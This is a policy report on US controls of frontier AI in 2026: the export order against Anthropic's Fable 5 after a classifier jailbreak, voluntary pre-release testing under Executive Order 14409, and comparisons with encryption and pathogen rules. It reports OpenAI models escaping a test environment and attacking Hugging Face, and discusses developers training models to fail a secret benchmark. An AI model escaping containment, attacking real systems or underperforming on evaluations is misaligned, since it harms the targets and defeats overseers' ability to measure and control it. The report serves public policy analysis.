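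All accounts agree that officials asked Amodei to withdraw the model and that he did not. They differ on how dangerous the bypass was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Someone close to the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, and did not describe the threat. People close to Anthropic also said the government had known about the release beforehand. One told Freifeld that officials had approved it, while another told Axios only that they had not objected.

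### How dangerous was the bypass?

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work that falls within this margin. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much more serious. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

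If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the bypass provided almost no uplift, because an attacker could have got the same help from weaker models without a bypass. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, and most of the letter's signatories had probably not seen the report.

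Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He may have been referring to the code for exploiting one flaw. An official could also reasonably worry that if researchers had found a minor bypass within two days of the release, someone else would soon find a major one. But that worry applies to every capable model if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

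Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. The figure does not cover unreported techniques. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the source of the government's risk assessments, although strong safeguards can still have flaws. On the public evidence, the bypass was minor. Officials may have secret evidence of something worse, but outsiders cannot assess it.

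### A letter to one company

Export control normally works through published rules. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter can look up whether it needs a licence to send one to a particular country. BIS can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

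BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. They often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS does not publish them or invite comments. Secrecy makes sense if officials suspect one foreign factory and do not want to alert it. It is harder to justify for an order whose effects Anthropic's customers worldwide noticed the same night, because only the reasoning was left to keep secret. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

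Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

- A regulation on military intelligence. BIS may require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this fear some factual basis. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented.
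- A statute on new technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies essential to national security.

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about each ground in a letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, and whether the department had followed the 2018 act's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public before treating a technology as emerging. Kessler later confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the order and said none had to, because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off that licence applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His explanation covers such letters in general and does not settle whether the second ground, emerging technology, requires its own process.

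### How using a model can count as an export

Suppose the contractor's maintenance assistant runs on Fable 5, and a mechanic at its Texas workshop is a Canadian on a temporary visa. The mechanic asks for the tightening force of a wheel bolt, and a server in the United States returns the answer. Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence for this, even though nothing crossed a border and the weights did not move.

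The order depended on two legal steps. The first is well established. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This applies, for example, when a company lets a foreign engineer study controlled blueprints in an American office. The second step, which was new, treated the use of a model as a release of the model.

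BIS had previously taken a different view of online services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights or code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS did not already have this power, but a bill passed by one chamber is fairly weak evidence of what an older law means.

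The department could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can use it to distill the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers this by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. This is a good reply, although distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a program.

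Another theory, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and those items might include equipment and software for cyberattacks. This theory at least concerns the model's dangerous outputs. It might justify blocking exploit code, but not harmless answers such as a figure for a wheel bolt, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

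The legal case is clearest for the weights, because anyone who has a copy has the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The government had already written a general rule on exporting AI models, which covered only their weights. The Biden administration issued this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, during its last week in office in January 2025. It mostly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also added model weights to the control list for the first time. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold from the 2023 order, and exempted weights that a developer had published. BIS issued the rule before taking public comments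 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Mayer Brown describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, companies never had to apply for licences under the rule's provisions on model weights.

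If the rule had survived, officials would have had a published category for Fable 5's weights. They could not have used it to stop a foreign customer from querying the model, because a query doesn't move the weights. The rule was narrower than the June order. It was also more predictable, because any developer could compare its training compute with the threshold. Just Security contrasts the administration's "hands off" approach to AI exports in 2025 with its sudden order to one company a year later.

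### Fewer limits than a declared emergency

The 2018 act is a permanent statute that did not require President Trump to declare an emergency, and Lutnick's letter had no expiry date. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, by contrast, the president must declare an emergency and report it to Congress, and the declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

In some ways the emergency act would have suited a hosted model better. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the Treasury has used it to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia. But the act does not allow controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The ordinary export statute also let the department act with fewer formalities than an emergency law would have required.

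The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its public comment requirement and the usual right to have a judge review whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order in Washington on 23 June, according to Mayer Brown and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond the export statute and that the model's outputs were informational materials. The department withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was legal. A judge can suspend an order within days, but 18 days is rarely long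 enough for a full decision. BIS could therefore use the same untested legal theory again.

### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is the need for speed. If someone really had made the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 available to the public, a month of public comments would have been far too slow. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's call, and they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. They also had a specific finding about one product, which is better evidence than BIS offered for its 2024 proposal. They withdrew the order once Anthropic had made changes.

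But the order was badly matched to the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy could, and the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials were attempting a safety measure "through the wrong instrument" and targeted foreigners only because export law was the one tool immediately available. This is plausible, because the eventual remedy was a classifier that applies to users of every nationality. Export law lets officials control who receives a product but has no obvious provision for ordering a company to repair one.

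The mismatch harmed people who posed no threat. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and several French politicians called for less dependence on American AI. CEPA argues that the order hurt defenders who were using the models to find flaws before attackers did. A contractor whose staff were all American would also have lost its maintenance assistant. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some companies might not know they depended on the models if their software automatically switched to the latest version. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers who had planned for an interruption could keep working. The department's own order led to this shutdown, whereas in 2024 BIS had worried about hostile actors disabling models that the country relied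 on.

Anthropic decided to cut off everyone, but it had little choice because the order took effect immediately, violations could bring criminal penalties, and the company could not check nationalities in real time. A few days' delay might have let it build such a check. Officials who feared an imminent attack would have thought a delay too risky, which makes the quality of their evidence more important.

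Nobody outside the government can judge that evidence, or tell whether other developers would have been treated the same way. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic says that weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's concerns only what the bypass unlocked, not the model's full ability. But other developers cannot work out from them what would trigger a letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme created that June. One person described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

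Secrecy also encouraged suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection. There is no public proof of a link, and the administration withdrew the order after 18 days, which is some evidence against a campaign to ruin the company.

Given what officials may have believed on 12 June, a pause of a few days while CAISI checked Amazon's report would have been easy to defend, but an open-ended order is much harder to justify. Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials by 15 June, and a test of whether weaker models could do the same things should not have taken two weeks. If the tests showed something more alarming, the government could at least have said so in general terms.

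### Anthropic's case for a power to block releases

Anthropic does not object to the government having this kind of power. It said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, before the order, Amodei had called in an essay for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The essay also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein quotes it. Anthropic has an interest in this outcome because a statute would also bind its competitors.

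A statute could still permit fast action. For example, it could let officials suspend a release for a week if they gave the company their technical reasons and let a judge see any classified evidence. The suspension would then lapse unless they justified an extension.

Such a law would need a measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and the industry has not agreed on one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the bypass of Fable 5 would score low on at least the first of these. Because the developers would be scoring flaws in their own products, a government tester should be able to check their results.

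## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order invites developers to let the government examine such models before release, and directs security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. If a model reaches a secret threshold, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it. The White House has not published the detailed framework, which it says it finished by its deadline of 1 August.

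### From a list of dangers to one ability

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, calls these models "covered frontier models". The 2023 definition required tens of billions of parameters and included several dangers, from weapons to models that evade human control. Under the new order, a model of any size can qualify, based only on its performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for "advanced cyber capabilities".

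| Model | 2023 definition | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, expert at hacking | Outside, because it is too small | Covered if it reaches the threshold |
| Very large, could help make a nerve agent, poor at hacking | Inside | Not covered |
| Very large, conceals its actions from its developer, poor at hacking | Inside | Not covered |

The order sensibly started with hacking, since by June 2026 there was much better evidence of that danger than of the others. But it leaves out biology, where governments depend most on tests.

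Such a benchmark also measures what a model can do rather than what it will do without being told. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports Hugging Face's finding that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. They would presumably have scored well on a hacking benchmark, but the score would not have indicated that they would attack a real company.

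### Who tests, and when

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, are jointly responsible for the benchmark and the framework. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose testers examined Fable 5's safeguards, has only a consulting role. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that this role was added late, because a May draft had left out the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

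According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see their major new models before and after release. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than NIST does. The NSA also reportedly uses Mythos, so it has its own interest in what these models can do and who gets them.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Suppose the vendor of the contractor's maintenance assistant plans to release a new model to these partners on 1 September and to the public, including the contractor, on 1 October. The government could have it from 2 August, two months before the contractor. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

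The order does not specify what officials should do with the model during this time. It does not mention testing safeguards, although the dispute over Fable 5 ten days later was about a way around them. Officials could use their access to test safeguards, but they could not tell from a high benchmark score whether the safeguards were good.

Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use. These controls might reduce the danger of another escape in the last month before launch, but they would come too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face if the developer was still testing an unfinished model.

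### What is voluntary

A developer can choose whether to ask for a decision on its model, whether to give the government access, and whether to work with officials to select the trusted partners. The order sets no penalty for refusing and gives the government no power to stop a release if the test results are alarming. It also states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". President Trump did not declare an emergency or cite a particular statute, and asking companies to cooperate required neither.

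But that promise applies only to the section on testing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department could use export law against Fable 5 without violating the order.

The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

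### Protecting data centres and models

Three days after the order, President Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). Its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Commerce Department had much the same aim in 2024, when it worried that hostile actors might disable or manipulate models in defence products.

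NSPM-11 also directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI technologies from attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. The leading developers need such help because they do not claim to be able to keep out a determined state, and an intelligence agency may know about foreign hackers' methods that the companies have never seen. However, the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no requirement for developers to protect their models' weights better.

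The order set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, launched on 14 July, according to the August edition of *AI* (2026), a newsletter on Washington from the law firm Mintz. Repairing software helps against every attacker, whichever model they use, so it does not depend on model developers' cooperation as testing does. According to the July edition, NSPM-11 has provisions on vendor control and contract accountability. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic presumably influenced these provisions.

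Like the 2024 reporting proposal, the scheme could create a new target. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. The official said that even if something was unclassified, the administration did not have to "broadcast" it to everyone.

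Officials went through the framework with AI companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the officials had no plans to publish it. Unnamed people have described some of its contents to the press. Nolan's sources describe covered models as closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but one said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

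Models with published weights are exempt for now, although Mitchell reports that officials are considering adding them. This is a serious gap, because testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can recall once they are downloaded. The exemption may matter less for the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

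Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first 132 pages the group received were almost entirely blacked out. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of another 60 pages, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the official's suggestion in August that the document was unclassified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The White House does not appear to have published the framework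 by 5 December.

The government had to list the records it was withholding. According to the list, the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework. Some of these records may concern Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department let approved organisations use from 26 June.

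### A licensing system in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. He points out that the public does not know which models it covers, who has seen the framework, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute has tested several leading American models.

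The argument rests largely on what happened in June. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after working closely with the government. The post objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A company that saw this may not feel free to refuse testing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* likewise expects participation to become nearly mandatory, because refusing could attract national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation.

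Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses, without any legislation, which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The 28 records support the claim about customers. The evidence that officials choose which companies can release a model is weaker, because the only known formal ban came under export law and lasted 18 days.

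Defenders of voluntary review can reply that it is much gentler than an emergency order. If officials had found the bypass of Fable 5 during a private review, Anthropic could have fixed the safeguards before any customer relied on the model. Developers may also share more with testers who cannot punish them for what they disclose.

Some supporters of light regulation prefer to go further in this direction. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves questions open.

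Both sides have a point, because they are comparing the scheme with different alternatives. It is milder than the June export order, but it offers developers less protection than a proper licensing law would. A licence applicant can normally read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. No developer is publicly known to have tried releasing a powerful model without a review, and the government's response when one does will show whether the scheme is really voluntary. If the Commerce Department responds with another letter, Conner's description will be accurate.

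### What a secret benchmark gains and loses

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but some may want a low score on this one because a covered model may reach customers a month later. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping the rest of its hacking ability. Keeping the tasks secret makes this much harder. It also keeps them out of training data, where a model might memorise the answers and appear more capable than it is. If the benchmark includes realistic attacks on real software, publishing it would also help hostile actors.

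However, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is closely related to real harm. Outside researchers could identify weaknesses in the public tests of Mythos Preview, such as tasks that had become too easy. If the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, only a few officials and the people they choose to consult can notice them, though the order lets the officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

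Chance can also affect whether a model reaches the threshold. If the benchmark had 50 tasks and the threshold was 30 successes, a model that succeeds at 55% of such tasks in the long run would still reach it more than a quarter of the time. A larger benchmark or repeated tests would reduce such errors, but the public does not know how many tasks there are or how often officials run them.

Much of this could be public without giving away the tasks. The NSA could publish the number of tasks, whether the simulated targets were defended, the margin of error, and how many models it had tested and designated. It could later report whether models above the threshold were used in real attacks more often than those below it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". This seems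 right, because a developer could not use a description of the procedure to cheat on the test. Without that description, even honest companies have to guess whether the government will cover their models.

### Evidence that outsiders could check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. It makes two proposals:

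- Independent assessors. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
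- Published criteria for trusted partners. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish what an organisation must do to qualify. A hospital group or a water company could then work out whether it was eligible for early access, and a rejected applicant could compare the decision with the criteria.

Publishing general criteria for choosing partners would be the easier change and would do more for the public. The 28 withheld records show that officials are already choosing partners. The government says it keeps the names secret because they come from companies' confidential customer lists, but general criteria would not reveal any names.

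The research centres would be independent of developers but less so of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a badly designed task or a statistical error, which would be an improvement, but the public would still have to trust people with security clearances. The proposal would be stronger if the centres also published an unclassified summary of how well the benchmark worked. The proposal would also take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review.

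### Proposals to make testing compulsory

A compulsory system of approval would probably need a new statute, because courts expect Congress to authorise such a major power clearly. Several proposals would create federal duties for developers, though not all of them would require a test before release:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus.
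- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which predates the order, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports. This would inform the government about work inside the companies, which a review of launch-ready models largely misses.

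None of these appears to have become law. Illinois has gone further and is, according to Mintz, the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. A bipartisan House draft from June would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unless Congress made an exception, that could suspend the Illinois audits without replacing them with a federal test.

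## Encryption and pathogen research: controls on knowledge that can be misused

The ability to find software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Before it wrote rules for AI models, the US government had twice struggled over how to control this kind of knowledge. In the 1990s it limited exports of strong encryption, which protects banks but also hides the messages of spies, and it dropped most of those limits in 2000. Since 2011 it has argued with scientists over which experiments on dangerous viruses to fund, and its rules on pathogens have become stricter.

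### Export limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until the 1970s it was largely the domain of the National Security Agency, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). When companies began to sell good encryption, officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it and that US intelligence would no longer be able to read their communications.

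The State Department put most encryption products on the munitions list, alongside weapons. A company could usually export mass-market software only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and every 128-bit key in about 10^22 years. The limits did not apply to sales within the United States, so software companies often made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export.

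Congress had ordered the 1996 study through a defence bill. The National Research Council concluded that policy should encourage the widespread use of cryptography, because businesses, individuals and the government all needed to protect information. It recommended that no law bar anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government set its policy through open public discussion. It said the export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) reported that the study also proposed research funding and penalties for using encryption in a crime. The Council accepted that strong encryption would help some criminals, but judged that weak encryption would do more harm.

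### A looser rule under an emergency power

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton moved encryption products, except those designed for military use, from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. His memorandum relied on an August 1994 executive order that had declared a national emergency when the export statute lapsed. He had renewed the emergency each year. It was mainly a gap in the law, and no attack or accident involving encryption had prompted it.

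Until 1996, encryption came under the Arms Export Control Act, a permanent statute. President Clinton replaced that strict control with a looser one under emergency law, so emergency rules are not always stricter. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) also required officials to put encryption back on the munitions list, where the law permitted, if a new export statute did not allow adequate controls.

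The president justified the export controls by stating that encryption used abroad "can jeopardize our foreign policy and national security interests" (Federal Register, 1996). This was plausible because US intelligence depended on intercepted messages, but outsiders could not easily test it. If a foreign company already sold an equally strong product, an export limit would cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone. The White House order allowed the Commerce Secretary to consider foreign products but did not require the controls to be relaxed because of them. In the order, the president also stated that judges could not review the question without exposing classified information.

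### Bernstein's lawsuit and the relaxation of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it and discuss it with other scientists. The State Department told him he needed a licence. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that judges almost never reviewed export licensing decisions, so exporters could realistically get into court only by claiming a constitutional violation. Bernstein argued that computer code is speech. A rule that makes people get official approval before they publish is a "prior restraint", which the First Amendment rarely allows.

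Bernstein won in the district court in 1996. After the president moved regulation of encryption to the Commerce Department, he had to challenge the new rules too, and he won again on 25 August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The judge suspended her order while the government appealed. On 6 May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists obtain a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

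The court withdrew the ruling on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government exempted publicly available source code from licensing. It also let companies export most retail encryption, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. The lawsuit probably helped bring this about, but software companies had lobbied for the same change, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

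The June 2026 order on Fable 5 also ended without a final ruling, but it lasted only 18 days. Bernstein had been in court for almost five years, and in 2002 he was still arguing that the looser rules were a prior restraint.

### What the weakened products cost later

A browser and a website begin each secure connection by agreeing on a type of encryption. In the 1990s, software makers added "export-grade" options so that American servers could communicate with the browsers sold abroad, which had weaker encryption. These options used 512-bit keys for RSA, a method that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys described earlier to give the same protection. Few people needed the export-grade options after 2000, but many servers still accepted them.

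In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several browsers made them accept the unrequested key. The attacker could factor the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic. Roughly a third of encrypted websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable at first.

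Two months later, another team announced Logjam, an attack that forced connections to use export-grade keys for Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself rather than a browser bug. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Most of those sites used one of two standard prime numbers. After about a week of computing on one of these primes, an attacker could break each new connection that used it in about a minute.

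Neither attack appears to have led to a publicly known major theft. The measurable harm was mostly the work of urgent repairs, 15 years after the government had abandoned the policy. But the researchers showed that a limit meant to stop foreigners from misusing encryption had left Americans open to tampering. A rule requiring AI developers to build in a secret override, for instance to let officials switch a model off, would carry the same danger, because a hostile actor could also look for the override.

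### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by one estimate from the early 2000s it killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011, two research teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) caused alarm by altering the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. Work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait is called gain-of-function research. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is over the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people.

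Supporters said that the ferret studies had identified mutations that could let the wild virus start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would use the published method to make a weapon. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013) explains that the government generally wants scientists to publish the research it funds because others can build on it, but that malicious people can read the same papers. Journals published both studies in 2012.

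GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors, reviewed evidence on the harms and benefits of gain-of-function research of this kind. None of its written sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research. One of the eight experts interviewed thought it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the other seven named no definite case. Seven of the eight said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments.

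The critics can therefore point to a laboratory demonstration that researchers can make a dangerous virus more transmissible, and to a serious but unproven suspicion about one pandemic. Waiting for a proven case would be unwise if that case might be a pandemic. But officials can't decide which experiments to stop from this argument alone.

### Pauses and reviews, 2014 to 2025

Scientists working on H5N1 observed a voluntary moratorium in 2012 and 2013. The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories unrelated to the ferret studies. Officials had found undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories and learned that workers might have been exposed, according to a Congressional Research Service note from that year.

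The U.S. Government (2014) announcement stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The government could only ask scientists with other funding to stop. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions.

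Officials expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took them more than three. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and in December the Department of Health and Human Services set up a review of proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. No other agency set up such a review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

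A broader policy, published in May 2024, would have combined this review with older rules on research that others could misuse. Institutions had a year to prepare. President Trump cancelled the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order that cancelled the change, directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to end funding for such work in China and other countries of concern. It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, 40 projects suspended in 2025 were to remain suspended even after the new policy appeared. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

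The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct agent. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

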